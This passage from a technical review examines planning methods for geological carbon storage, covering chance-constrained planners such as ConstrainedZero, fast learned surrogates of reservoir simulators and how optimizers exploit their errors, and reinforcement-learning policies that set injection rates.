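A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of failure stay below a stated limit. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

P(a failure at any time) ≤ Δ

The reward no longer needs a leak penalty. A leak also counts the same whenever it happens, so one in year 500 uses up as much of the allowance as one in year 5. This is the main attraction for underground projects.

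A limit on the probability of failure can change the decision. Suppose the limit at the invented site is 1%, and a leak the pilot catches in time does not count as a failure. This limit rules out immediate injection, which has a 5% risk, and allows the pilot only if it catches at least 80% of leaks. When the planner chose by expected points, catching 20% was enough. A 5% limit would allow both plans.

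So the choice of limit matters as much as the choice of penalty, although a probability is easier to debate in public than a number of penalty points. The right limit also depends on the number of sites. If 20 independent sites each have a 5% chance of leaking, there is a 64% chance that at least one will leak.

A plain chance constraint ignores the size of a leak, so a seep of a few kilograms counts the same as a blowout. A designer can instead limit the probability of leaks above a certain size, or limit the average severity of the worst cases. Some planners are built for the second approach, such as the one in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025).

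It also matters when the planner applies the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes 10 points of wheel damage. The rover must keep its expected damage to 5 or less. It then gets a reading that raises the chance of rocks to 80%, and the expected damage from tunnel A to 8. The mathematically optimal plan is still to drive in, because the limit applies to the average expected damage calculated at the outset. At that point, the rover was equally likely to get a reading that lowered the expected damage to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

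Similarly, if 4% of simulated futures contain an alarm that always means a leak is coming, a storage planner could ignore every such alarm and still meet a 5% limit set at the start. To prevent this, Ho and colleagues reapply the limit after every possible history of readings, accounting for the damage already expected along the way. Some such rule seems essential, because no operator would accept a plan that ignores the alarm it was designed to respond to.

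### How ConstrainedZero works

ConstrainedZero, which Moss and colleagues tested on the spillpoint model, plans under a chance constraint. It extends the same group's earlier planner, *BetaZero* (2023), which combines a tree search with a neural network. BetaZero learns from simulated experience which beliefs are promising and which actions are worth trying, so the search needs no hand-written, problem-specific rules. ConstrainedZero replaces BetaZero's penalty for leaks with a limit on the chance of failure, and adds a network output that estimates that chance.

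Training takes place before the project begins. The program simulates many complete projects, choosing every action by tree search. For each step it stores the belief, how strongly the search favored each action, the total reward from that point on, and whether any failure followed. The network learns from these records to take a belief and suggest actions (the policy output), estimate future reward (the value output), and estimate the chance of a leak at any later time (the failure output). The improved network then guides another round of simulated projects, which supply better training data for the next version. The network for carbon storage is fairly small, with 510 inputs and four layers of 128 units.

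Once trained, the planner runs a fresh search before each decision, repeating these steps many times:

1. From the current belief, it picks an action whose estimated chance of failure is within the limit. It favors actions with high estimated value and actions that the policy output recommends but the search has seldom tried.
2. It simulates the action and a possible reading, updates the belief, and records what share of the belief fails immediately.
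3. When it reaches a belief that is new to the search, it stops there and takes the network's estimates of future reward and future failure.
4. It passes both estimates back up the tree and averages them with earlier ones.
5. It adjusts the limit for that belief.

Carbon leaked in five of the planner's 100 storage runs, which matches its 5% limit but is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The policy output alone, without search, did almost as well, with leaks in 6% of runs and an average of 2.45 points, against 2.62 for the full planner. Most of the planner's performance therefore came from its training in the simulator, and the search at decision time added little.

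Moss and colleagues also compared the limit with ordinary penalties on a standard puzzle in which an agent has to work out its position before stopping. ConstrainedZero met its 1% limit and balanced safety and reward better than BetaZero did with any of the penalties they tried, which ranged from 10 to 1,000. This is decent evidence that a limit saves a lot of tuning, though the puzzle doesn't involve slow harm.

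### A limit that can rise

The adjustment in the final step deserves a closer look, because it can relax the limit that the user set.

The working threshold starts at the target, here 5%. Whenever the estimated chance of failure for an action is above the threshold, the threshold goes up by 0.95η, where η is a small step size. Otherwise it goes down by 0.05η. The program then keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried so far, so that at least one action is always available. Finally, it uses the higher of this threshold and the original 5%, so the limit can be looser than the target but never tighter.

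Suppose that after a bad survey result, the three actions tried so far have estimated failure chances of 8%, 12% and 30%, all above the 5% limit. The threshold jumps to 8%, and the planner takes the safest of the three. This is reasonable, since an operator with gas already in the ground has to do something. But the threshold can then keep rising in small steps until the 12% action also qualifies. At the step size in the published tests, 0.00001, this would take more than 4,000 upward steps. Moss and colleagues found that with larger steps the planner took more risks and earned more reward, so the step size is also a safety setting, though a less visible one than the 5% limit.

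The method comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which deals with forecasting. A program predicts a range for, say, tomorrow's volatility in a share price. If the actual figure falls outside the range, the program widens the next one; otherwise, it narrows it. Over time, the share of misses settles at the chosen level, however the market behaves.

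In forecasting, this method compares each prediction with what happened and makes the program more cautious after a miss. In ConstrainedZero, it compares the planner's risk estimate with the planner's own threshold and makes the planner more tolerant of risk when the estimate is high, and nothing in this loop checks whether a reservoir leaks.

Moss and colleagues write that the earlier work proves the threshold converges exactly to the desired target. What Gibbs and Candès prove is that the frequency of misses converges, and they give a bound on how quickly. After *T* updates with step size η and target Δ, the observed frequency is within

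(max{Δ, 1 − Δ} + η) / (Tη)

of the target, if the threshold starts at the target. With the planner's settings this is about 95,000 divided by *T*. Even if the theorem carried over unchanged, it would promise nothing until after 95,000 updates at the same belief, and it would take 1.9 million to bring the gap below five percentage points. The planner's extra rules for keeping the threshold within bounds mean that the theorem doesn't carry over unchanged anyway.

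Moss and colleagues acknowledge that planning with approximations may cause deviations from the target, but they point out that the adaptive version reached its target in tests while the fixed version missed badly, with a 69% failure rate. They attribute that rate to the fixed limit taking no account of how the planner's actions turn out. Another possible reason is their selection formula, which multiplies an action's score by zero if the action exceeds the limit. When every action tried so far exceeds it, they all score zero and the choice between them is arbitrary. If that happened often, the simpler rule of taking the lowest-risk action when none meets the limit might have worked just as well.

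### Adding up risk over time

ConstrainedZero also has to combine the chance of failing now, *p*, with the chance of failing later, *p′*. It uses

p + (1 − p) p′

which is correct if the two failures are independent. Underground they usually aren't, because the same rock is there at every step.

Suppose 10% of the possible reservoirs have a fault that leaks at both of two steps, and the rest never leak. The true chance of a leak is 10%, but the formula gives 19%. Over 20 such steps, the formula would give 88%. When a bad site stays bad, this error makes the planner too cautious. If some reservoirs leak only early and others only late, the formula can instead understate the chance of a leak, but by at most *p* times *p′*, which is a quarter of a percentage point when both are 5%.

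So the independence assumption is less worrying for a safety engineer than it first appears. It could still cause problems indirectly, because an exaggerated estimate is more likely to lead to a higher threshold.

A more direct concern is that the planner can discount later failures by multiplying *p′* by a factor δ (different from the δ in the Ramsey rule). The network learns from undiscounted outcomes, but the search applies δ to its estimate at each level of the tree on the way back to the current decision. With δ at 0.95 and a search ten levels deep, an 8% chance of a late leak would count as 4.8% and pass a 5% limit. Moss and colleagues describe δ as equivalent to a chance that the project ends at each step. But gas stays in the rock after a storage project ends, so δ should be 1 for this use.

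### Later planners

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that ConstrainedZero trains its failure estimate in advance, so the error from differences between simulated and real data is unknown. Their planner removes any action that breaks the safety rule from the search tree and undoes its effect on the averages stored there. Whenever the search stops, the remaining actions are safe according to the tree built so far. This avoids a drifting threshold, but the tree also comes from a model, so their objection applies to their own method too, though less severely.

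A different approach handles safety outside the search. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, use one controller to reach the goal, another to gather information, and a filter that overrides unsafe commands. In 100 simulated runs of a robot that must find its position near a forbidden zone, their system succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 56% for the best tree-search planner. They compared it with the constrained planners of Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer but not with ConstrainedZero.

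The filter guarantees safety only from one measurement to the next, and the risk accumulates. If each interval is guaranteed to be 99% safe, the guarantee over 20 intervals is only 82%. To guarantee 95% over 540 yearly measurements (40 years of injection and 500 years afterwards), the chance of failure in each interval would have to be below about one in 10,500. The formula that Vahs and colleagues use requires at least 10,500 independent particles for this. A computer can handle that many particles, but they would not all be independent in a filter that suffers from particle depletion.

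A more basic mismatch is timing. Vahs and colleagues separate the jobs because a robot's safety depends on fast reactions, while exploring and reaching the goal need longer plans. In carbon storage, safety is the slowest part of the problem. A robot can turn away from a wall at the last moment, but an operator has no comparable way to steer gas that is already moving towards a fault. The method in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) has the same difficulty, because it estimates whether an action will cause a violation within a fixed short horizon, which would not cover a leak that takes 80 years to develop.

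A guarantee can also be true on average and weak for a particular site. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) guarantees a success rate across planning problems drawn at random from the same source. Suppose 90 of 100 storage sites are certain to be safe and the other ten each have a 50% chance of leaking. The average risk is 5%, which meets a 5% limit even though the people living above those ten sites face a 50% risk. The method also needs comparable past problems, and storage sites are few and differ a lot.

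*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (November 2026) describes the newest of these planners, which learns a model from recorded data and plans inside it. According to the paper, the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment". The method assumes that the data include violations as well as safe operation, and that every observation contains a measurement of the distance to the nearest violation. A storage operator has almost no recorded leaks and no instrument that measures the distance to one, so both the leak data and the distance measurements would have to come from a simulator.

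## Planning with a fast learned copy of the simulator

The spillpoint model runs fast enough for a planner to search thousands of possible futures before each decision. Simulators that track gas, brine and pressure through three-dimensional rock are much slower. In *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty*, Han and Durlofsky (2026) needed about 13 minutes on 32 processor cores to simulate 100 years at a site with two faults. At that speed, the 5,000 runs per decision in Corso and colleagues' test would take about 45 days.

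Searching through many plans can find one that works better than the standard plan. Han and Durlofsky tried 100 random injection schedules on one simulated reservoir. The standard schedule hit a pressure limit and stored only 92.4 million of the intended 100 million tonnes of CO2. The best random schedule stored all 100 million, and 60.1 million tonnes were still free to move after a century, compared with 68.7 million under the standard schedule.

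A surrogate makes larger searches practical. According to slides published by NETL, the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, searching through 600 injection plans takes 1,200 hours with a physics-based simulator and nine minutes with a surrogate. The slides call this 80,000 times faster, but the two times differ by a factor of 8,000. Reinforcement learning needs even more runs. In *Optimization of geological carbon storage operations with multimodal latent dynamic model*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say the computing that simulation requires is a main reason why so few people have used reinforcement learning for carbon storage. They trained their program inside a surrogate instead. The program found a more profitable plan than two conventional search methods and used over 60% less computing.

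The surrogate saves time only after a lot of upfront computing, because it has to learn from examples that the slow simulator produces. Han and Durlofsky ran 4,000 simulations, which would take about 36 days one after another, and then spent 14 hours on training. But engineers can run the training simulations in parallel on many machines, and can reuse the finished surrogate for any number of plans at that site. Groundwater planners, including one for the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, use surrogates for the same reason.

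### How a Fourier neural operator works

The Fourier neural operator is one of the standard designs. Its input is a stack of maps on the same grid, showing features such as rock porosity and well positions. A single number, such as the temperature, becomes a map with the same value everywhere. The output is another stack of maps, which might show the pressure at each date or the gas saturation (the share of the pore space that gas fills).

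The name comes from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves. Long waves describe the broad shape and short waves describe edges and fine detail. In the version that Zingaro, Gracie and Leonenko (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Geological Carbon Sequestration*, tested, the network works as follows:

1. In each grid cell, it mixes the input values into a list of 36 numbers, which gives 36 new maps.
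2. It applies the Fourier transform to turn each map into waves.
3. It keeps only the longest waves, up to a fixed cutoff in each direction, and multiplies them by weights that it learned in training.
4. It turns the waves back into maps.
5. It adds a second set of maps, made by mixing the 36 numbers within each cell, and sets any negative totals to zero.
6. After five rounds of steps 2 to 5, it converts the 36 numbers in each cell into a prediction.

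In symbols, one round is

v′ = σ(F⁻¹(R · F(v)) + Wv)

where *v* is the stack of maps, *F* is the Fourier transform, *R* holds the learned weights for the waves, *W* does the mixing within each cell and σ sets negative values to zero.

Each wave stretches across the whole map, so a change in one place can affect every other place in a single round. This suits pressure, which spreads smoothly over long distances. It suits gas less well, because a plume has a sharp front that can't be represented without the short waves that step 3 discards.

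Zingaro and colleagues trained five designs on the same 4,500 simulations and tested them on 500 others. The plain Fourier neural operator predicted pressure most accurately, with an R² of 0.972 (a perfect match would be 1). For gas, it was less accurate than a hybrid containing a U-Net, a type of network that is better at fine local detail. The hybrid scored 0.967 for gas but took 63 hours to train, compared with 28 for the plain operator. On one of the harder examples, all five designs scored between 0.89 and 0.93 for gas.

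A blurred front is a problem in a safety tool because it makes these surrogates least accurate at the edge of the plume, where a leak would begin.

### The carbon storage study by Wang and colleagues

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues is the fullest test of a planner with such a surrogate. Its aquifer is a grid of 80 by 80 by 8 cells with an unknown porosity map. The planner first places a monitoring well, then three injection wells in years 1, 11 and 21. Each well gives a noisy measurement of the porosity where it is drilled, and the monitoring well also records how much gas reaches it over time. The planner can use these measurements to choose the next location.

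The surrogate has four parts. One Fourier neural operator predicts the gas saturation throughout the 30 years of injection from the well locations, the drilling order, the porosity map and several rock and fluid properties. A second one takes the resulting gas map in place of the well information and predicts the following 500 years, so errors from the first period can carry over into the second. Two smaller networks convert these maps into totals for trapped gas, gas still free to move and gas that has left the aquifer. The surrogate runs about a thousand times faster than the simulator.

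The planner uses POMCPOW, with 100 searches per decision. Its score adds 10 points for each million tonnes trapped, and subtracts 1 point for each million tonnes still free and 1,000 for each million tonnes that escapes. The published scores are close to the undiscounted totals, so the discount factor of 0.99 seems to apply once per decision rather than once per year. Since there are only a few decisions, late leaks would keep most of their weight in the score. With a yearly discount, an escape in year 500 would count for less than 1% of its full weight.

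Wang and colleagues compared the planner with experts, who chose locations from their knowledge of the geology and of how fluids flow. They report results for ten test reservoirs and, separately, for a single reservoir that they use as a showcase:

| Planner compared with experts | Ten reservoirs | Showcase reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Gas escaped | 87% less | 98.8% less |
| Gas trapped | 4% more | 16.3% more |

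The ten-reservoir figures are the ones to quote. The paper's discussion section attributes the 87% figure to the showcase reservoir, which has probably caused some confusion. Random well placement released about 2.9 times as much gas as the experts' plans did.

The planner's plans lost an average of 0.9 million tonnes. If the 87% refers to the same ten runs, the experts' plans lost about 7 million tonnes on average, or 12% of the 59 million injected. Even the planner's plans lost 1.5%, while BEIS expects a typical offshore site to lose less than 0.1% over 125 years. A leaky test site is useful for telling planners apart, but results from it are weak evidence of how much leakage a planner would prevent at a site that a regulator would approve.

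The planner also could not reject a site, because it could only choose well locations. Its average score was −594, while injecting nothing would have scored zero, so the best decision for an average reservoir under the study's scoring was not to inject.

### What monitoring was worth in the simulations

Wang and colleagues also ran the planner without a monitoring well, and then with repeated seismic surveys in place of the well. These are the averages over ten reservoirs, with the standard error of each score:

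| Monitoring | Gas escaped (million tonnes) | Gas trapped (million tonnes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 30.5 | −1,263 ± 485 |
| One monitoring well | 0.9 | 30.9 | −594 ± 368 |
| Repeated seismic surveys | 0.8 | 30.4 | −476 ± 158 |

An engineer would expect this order, because a planner that learns more about the rock after the first well can put the second and third in safer places. The benefit comes entirely from better placement, since the planner could not plug a leak or stop injecting.

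Ten reservoirs are too few to measure these differences precisely. The scores with and without a monitoring well differ by 669 points, only slightly more than the uncertainty in that difference if the two sets of runs are independent. The difference between the well and the seismic surveys is far smaller than its uncertainty. The standard errors suggest that the amount that escaped with a monitoring well varied by more than a million tonnes between reservoirs, so a few bad reservoirs probably account for most of the average.

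The simulated surveys also made the problem easier than it is in the field. Wang and colleagues produced them by slightly blurring the true gas map, whereas field surveyors have to use echoes to infer where the gas is.

### Did the simulator or the surrogate keep score?

The surrogate's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.3 million tonnes for escaped gas. That is more than twice the average escape of 0.9 million tonnes. The paper also gives an average error of 0.015 relative to the overall size of the masses. For a mass of 59 million tonnes, that is an error of about 0.9 million tonnes, as large as the average escape.

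So it matters a lot which model produced the final results, and the paper does not specify. It describes the simulator as governing how the gas moves, which suggests that the simulator produced them. But it also describes the surrogate as a stand-in for the whole "decision environment", which could mean that the surrogate did. Wang and colleagues recommend checking any plan in a more accurate model before using it, but they don't say whether they did so for these ten reservoirs.

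The comparison is fair if the plans were scored with the simulator rather than its learned surrogate. The planner did well even though the surrogate was too crude to measure the leaks the planner was preventing. This is possible because a planner only needs to rank the plans correctly.

If the surrogate was used to score the plans, the monitoring results are almost useless. Averaging ten independent errors of 2.3 million tonnes leaves an error of about 0.7 million, which equals the apparent benefit of the monitoring well and is seven times the gap between the well and the seismic surveys. Some of the error would cancel if it affected every plan equally, and the surrogate may be more accurate for plans that hardly leak, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The experts' plans lost about 6 million tonnes more than the planner's, which is too much for random error to explain, so the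 planner would probably still do better, though the exact figure of 87% would not be reliable.

A further experiment by Wang and colleagues has the same gap. They trained a cruder surrogate on 1,700 examples instead of 12,000, which raised the typical error for escaped gas to 3.6 million tonnes. They found that planning with it gave clearly worse scores, which supports their advice that accuracy matters, provided that one trusted model scored both sets of plans. They report the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 42. The standard form of this statistic cannot exceed 1, so the number is either a mistake or comes from a non-standard version.

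### How an optimizer finds a surrogate's errors

Random errors become a bias once somebody searches for the best prediction. Imagine a set of plans that would all leak exactly 10 million tonnes, and a surrogate that is right on average but has a typical error of 2.3 million. The optimizer picks the plan with the lowest predicted leak:

| Plans compared | Predicted leak of the chosen plan | True leak |
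|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| 100 | 4.2 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million tonnes | 10 million tonnes |

The surrogate is no worse in the last row than in the first, but the optimizer has had more chances to find a plan whose performance the surrogate overestimates. A faster surrogate makes this problem worse because it encourages longer searches.

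If the plans differ in quality by much more than the surrogate's error, the search will still find a good one. Tree search also averages the surrogate's predictions over many possible porosity maps, which cancels some of the random error but not errors that depend on the plan, such as consistently underestimating leaks from wells near a certain fault.

The bias can be larger than in the table when the search reaches plans unlike the surrogate's training examples. Engineers usually train a surrogate on randomly chosen plans, but an optimized plan is unusual by design. It may put all the wells in one corner or run every well close to its pressure limit. The training set contains few plans like that, so the surrogate's errors on them are likely to be larger.

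This bias also gives the planner an unfair advantage over experts when the surrogate scores both sets of plans. The planner chose the plans that the surrogate scored highest, while the experts chose theirs without using it.

An optimizer can exploit a badly chosen goal in much the same way, but the fix is different. In JPT's *Carbon capture and storage*, an engineer describes searching for the most valuable layout of wells for injecting gas and pumping out brine. The search kept putting the brine wells next to the injectors. This layout had the highest calculated value, but the brine wells then brought much of the carbon dioxide back up. A perfect simulator would not have prevented this, because the goal did not rule it out. Zheng, Ma and colleagues, in *Carbon capture and storage*, address a similar gap by making their search also minimize small earthquakes and ground movement.

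### Rechecking plans in the simulator

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen plan through the slow simulator. Tang and Durlofsky (2024) did this in *Graph Network Surrogate Model for Optimizing the Placement of Horizontal Injection Wells*, using a simulated aquifer modelled on one in Illinois. They looked for positions for four horizontal wells that would minimize the spread of 40 million tonnes of gas injected over 20 years. The plan also had to keep the gas inside the storage area and the well pressures below a cap.

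Each search tried up to 1,200 layouts, which would take 160 hours with the simulator, at eight minutes per run, or 80 minutes with the surrogate. Tang and Durlofsky ran three searches with the simulator and six with the surrogate, then simulated the surrogate's best layouts to measure each prediction's error. The surrogate searches found layouts about as good as those from the simulator searches.

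This is the most direct evidence here that planning with a surrogate can work, but the problem was easier than Wang and colleagues'. The rock was fully known and the simulation ended when injection did, so the surrogate never had to predict what would happen over the following centuries, when a slow leak would develop.

Rechecking takes more work when the rock is uncertain, because one successful run shows only that the plan is safe in one possible reservoir. The engineer has to repeat the run for many reservoirs drawn from the belief. If none of 59 such runs leaks, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in the simulator is below 5%. At 13 minutes each, the 59 runs take about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues' planner drills a new injection well only every ten years, so there is no good reason to skip this check. The result still depends on the simulator modelling the rock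 accurately.

### Ensembles and retraining

An ensemble can help the search find better plans by identifying doubtful predictions, whereas a recheck can only reject bad plans. The engineer trains several surrogates with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and treats a prediction as doubtful where they disagree. The planner can then score each plan by the worst of the surrogates' predictions instead of their average. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for sustainable geoenergy*, recommend ensembles as one default method, along with physical checks and a return to the trusted simulator when a surrogate is extrapolating. One quick physical check for a model like Wang and colleagues' is whether the trapped, free and escaped gas add up to the amount injected.

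Agreement among surrogates is weaker evidence than it looks, because surrogates trained on the same simulations can make the same errors. If none of those simulations included a leak along a certain kind of fault, the whole ensemble may predict with high confidence that no leak will occur there.

Retraining deals with the blind spot more directly. The engineer simulates the plans the search ranked highest, adds the results to the training data, retrains the surrogate and searches again. Each round corrects the errors that the previous search exploited. Bayesian optimization, which *Bayesian Optimization for Field-Scale Geological Carbon Storage* applies to gas injection, builds this loop into the search. Its surrogate estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the program chooses the next plan to simulate partly for its good predicted result and partly for its uncertainty. When the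 operator chooses what to drill, uncertainty should instead count against a plan.

### How accurate recent surrogates are

Surrogates from 2026 are fairly accurate on cases that resemble their training data. The table includes the basic U-Net that comes with *FlowersBench*, whose developers did not try to optimize it, and a surrogate from *A Trainable-by-Parts Operator Learning Framework* (2026). The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked.

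| Surrogate | Period predicted | Accuracy on familiar kinds of case |
|---|---|---|
| Zingaro and colleagues | 30 years of injection | R² of 0.967 for gas and 0.972 for pressure |
| *A Trainable-by-Parts Operator Learning Framework* | 3 years of injection | Error of 5% for gas and 0.04% for pressure |
| Han and Durlofsky | 50 years of injection, 50 after | Median error of 0.028 in gas saturation; 0.2–5% for pressure and site totals |
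| *FlowersBench* | 50 years of injection, 500 after | Relative error of 26% for gas |

Han and Durlofsky's surrogate is the most useful of these for planning, because it accepts different injection schedules and correctly predicts when a well will hit its pressure limit and have to inject more slowly. Predicting only the readings at two monitoring wells and a few totals, instead of full maps, saves effort.

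*FlowersBench* shows that a fast learned model can make large errors on rock unlike its training data. Its U-Net takes 0.015 seconds to predict what the simulator computes in about 40 minutes, although on a coarser grid and for gas only. The developers trained it on rock with a single fault or a pair of facing faults, sometimes with one smaller fault added, and then tested it on rock cut by several parallel faults. The relative error averaged 65% and reached 98% by the end of the 500 years after injection, close to the roughly 100% error of a model that predicts no gas anywhere.

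The average error per grid cell fell from a peak of 0.123 to 0.075 during the same centuries, because the gas was spreading out and getting thinner. Someone who looked only at this average would miss the failure and think the surrogate was improving.

A surrogate's accuracy does not always collapse on unfamiliar ground. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a surrogate for surveys that map the ground by its electrical response. Its error was 5.2% in the Australian region where it was trained, 5.4% in Wisconsin and 6.6% in Denmark, but 11.8% in Zeeland in the Netherlands. An operator cannot assume the error will be low at a new site, so it makes sense to measure it against a few dozen simulations of that site before planning anything.

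Of the surrogates in this section, only Wang and colleagues' has a published error for the amount of gas that escapes, the number a safety planner needs most. Zingaro and colleagues' simulations have sealed tops and bottoms, and those in *FlowersBench* are closed on every side. A surrogate can therefore score very well on either dataset without predicting a leak through the caprock.

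## Adjusting carbon dioxide injection as measurements arrive

Once injection starts, the operator keeps choosing well rates for decades, and each choice can use all the measurements so far. The operator can ignore the measurements and follow a fixed schedule. The usual alternative is to update the site model whenever new data arrive and then plan again. A newer option is to train a policy in simulation before the project begins, then use it to set rates directly from the measurements.

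### The fixed schedule and the conventional loop

A fixed schedule sets every injection rate for the project in advance. Engineers can optimize it for a single model of the site or for the average result over many possible models, an approach called robust optimization. Either way, the schedule does not change in response to what happens at the wells.

Reservoir engineers call the conventional way of using new data closed-loop reservoir management. Nasir and Durlofsky (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems*, describe it as a cycle:

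1. Engineers draw up a set of models, each a possible version of the site.
2. They search for the well settings, from now until the end of the project, that give the best average result over the whole set.
3. The operator applies only the first of those settings and records the flows and pressures that follow.
4. Engineers adjust the models until they reproduce all the measurements so far. This is history matching.
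5. They return to step 2 with the adjusted models.

Step 4 is difficult because many different models can fit the same readings. It works best with rich data. *Performance of an open-source image-based history matching framework for CO2 storage* (2025) describes matching simulations to photographs of gas spreading through the FluidFlower laboratory model. It recommends measuring the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much gas would have to move, and how far, to turn the simulated plume into the real one. A plume with the right shape in slightly the wrong place then has a small mismatch, whereas a pixel-by-pixel comparison would give it a large one. The final simulations agreed well with the experiment, but such photographs can't be taken of a real reservoir.

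The loop also takes a lot of computation, since every round needs many simulations. Nasir and Durlofsky add that the plan usually has to respect the operating limits in all or nearly all of the models, so a few improbable ones can force the rates down. That is a drawback in oil production, but in carbon dioxide storage, a plan that stays within its pressure limits in every plausible model is close to what a safety engineer would ask for.

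### Training a policy in advance

Reinforcement learning does most of the computing before the project begins. The program starts with a more or less random policy, runs it in a simulator, receives a reward at each step and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher total rewards.

Most of the programs in this section have two parts. The actor is the policy itself, which picks the well rates. The critic estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each simulated step, the program moves the critic's estimate towards

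r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a step earns 1 point, the critic expects 10 points from the next step onwards, and γ is 0.95. The target is then 10.5. If the critic's earlier estimate was 9, it rises, and the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again.

All the trial and error takes place in simulation. At the site, the finished policy only converts readings into injection rates, which is almost instant.

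Nasir and Durlofsky tested such a policy against the conventional loop and a robust fixed schedule on oil production, where wells inject water to push the oil out. The learned policy earned 15% more than the fixed schedule in two-dimensional models and 33% more in three-dimensional ones. It earned only 4% more than the loop on average, but used 76% less computing. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from responding to data, which the loop also does, and the main reason to prefer the learned policy is that it needs less computing.

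### Eleven wells over forty years

Fotias and Gaganis applied this approach to carbon dioxide storage. Every two years, their policy resets eleven wells, three that inject gas and eight that pump out brine. The reward rises with the amount of gas that stays underground and falls with the amount of brine handled and the amount of gas that comes up the brine wells. It also includes a small bonus for keeping the storage rate within a target range.

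The researchers trained the policies on a set of model reservoirs and tested them on a simulated reservoir held out from training. The policy that received the full history of well readings trained for 90,000 steps, or 4,500 complete projects covering 180,000 years of simulated operation.

Each two-year block of readings contains nine samples of 30 quantities, such as flow rates and well pressures. The main comparison was between policies with different information:

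| What the policy received | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and gas throughout the reservoir, plus current well readings | 19.61 | 19.60 |
| Current well readings only | 18.82 | 18.35 |
| All well readings since the start | 19.65 | 19.62 |
| Current readings, with a critic that saw less and less of the reservoir during training | 19.62 | 18.95 |
| All well readings, with extra critics that saw the whole reservoir during training | 19.62 | 19.62 |

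The policy given the full history of well readings did as well as the one given data on the whole reservoir. This is encouraging because an operator would have those readings. The history could help because high pressure at a well may mean either that the surrounding rock is tight or that the well has just taken in a lot of gas, and earlier readings help distinguish the two.

Part of the gain may come from tracking time rather than from learning about the rock. The history starts as a row of zeros and fills up by one block at each step, so it also shows how far the project has progressed. The policy with only current readings lacks this information. A fixed schedule can also set injection by date, without using any measurements.

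Fotias and Gaganis did not compare the policies with a good fixed schedule, a test that would have settled this. They also did not run the conventional loop, although they present their method as an alternative to it. A policy with a memory beat one without by 7% on final score, or 4% on best score, but the results do not show whether it would beat the engineers' usual method.

### Retraining after a change at the site

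Fotias and Gaganis then altered the test reservoir in three ways. In the first, one injection well was stuck at its minimum rate. In the second, the reservoir had a leak, and the reward included a penalty whenever the gas saturation in a marked region passed a threshold. In the third, barriers divided the reservoir into compartments and restricted the movement of fluid and pressure between some of the wells.

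For each change, they compared two ways of retraining the policy. Direct retraining continued the trial and error in the altered simulator. The other method also used a learned dynamics model, a surrogate that predicts how the well readings and rewards will develop. Each method could use up to 800 steps in the altered simulator, which is 40 complete runs.

For the leak and the blocked connections, the model-based method works as follows:

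1. A network from the earlier training compresses the history of well readings into a short list of numbers, *z*. This network stays fixed.
2. The dynamics model, trained on the unaltered reservoirs, takes *z* and a set of well rates *a* and predicts the next *z* and the reward.
3. The program takes some steps in the altered simulator and trains a correction for the difference between these predictions and the actual results.
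4. The policy practises inside the corrected model, with 3,200 imagined steps for every 40 in the simulator.
5. The program repeats this for 20 rounds.

In symbols, the corrected prediction is

z′ ≈ f(z, a) + c(z, a)

where *f* is the old model and *c* is the correction. A second correction adjusts the predicted reward, which matters most for the leak because of the new penalty. The idea is sensible, since much of what the old model learned about the reservoir still holds after the change, and 800 steps are too few to learn everything again. The lost injector needed no correction. Fotias and Gaganis fixed that well at its minimum rate in both the simulator and the dynamics model.

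They designed eight variants of the method by combining four types of dynamics model with two versions of the compressing network. Their tables list final scores for six of the eight under each condition:

| Change | Direct retraining | Best model-based variant | Worst listed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost injector | 11.6 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| Leak | −5.6 | 10.6 | −16.0 |
| Blocked connections | 12.5 | 14.4 | 12.4 |

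The headline comparison uses whichever variant finished highest, which overstates the method's advantage. In the leak case, though, four of the six variants finished between 9.4 and 10.6, so choosing the best one afterwards does not explain the large gap. The worst variant is a more serious concern, because an operator has one site and must choose a variant in advance, and the wrong choice here would have been much worse than direct retraining.

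Results under normal conditions would not have helped with that choice, because the variant that did best in the lost-injector test had the lowest final score of the eight on the unaltered reservoir.

Chance may also have affected the scores. Training depends on random numbers, and the usual check is to repeat it with several random seeds. Fotias and Gaganis say they did not do a full study of this kind, and they tested each policy with one run per round on one reservoir. Chance is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap in the leak case, but it could easily explain the 1.9-point gap for blocked connections, where one variant finished slightly below direct retraining.

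Direct retraining was also a weak baseline, because in the lost-injector test the retrained policy performed much worse than the original left unchanged.

### Somebody has to find the leak first

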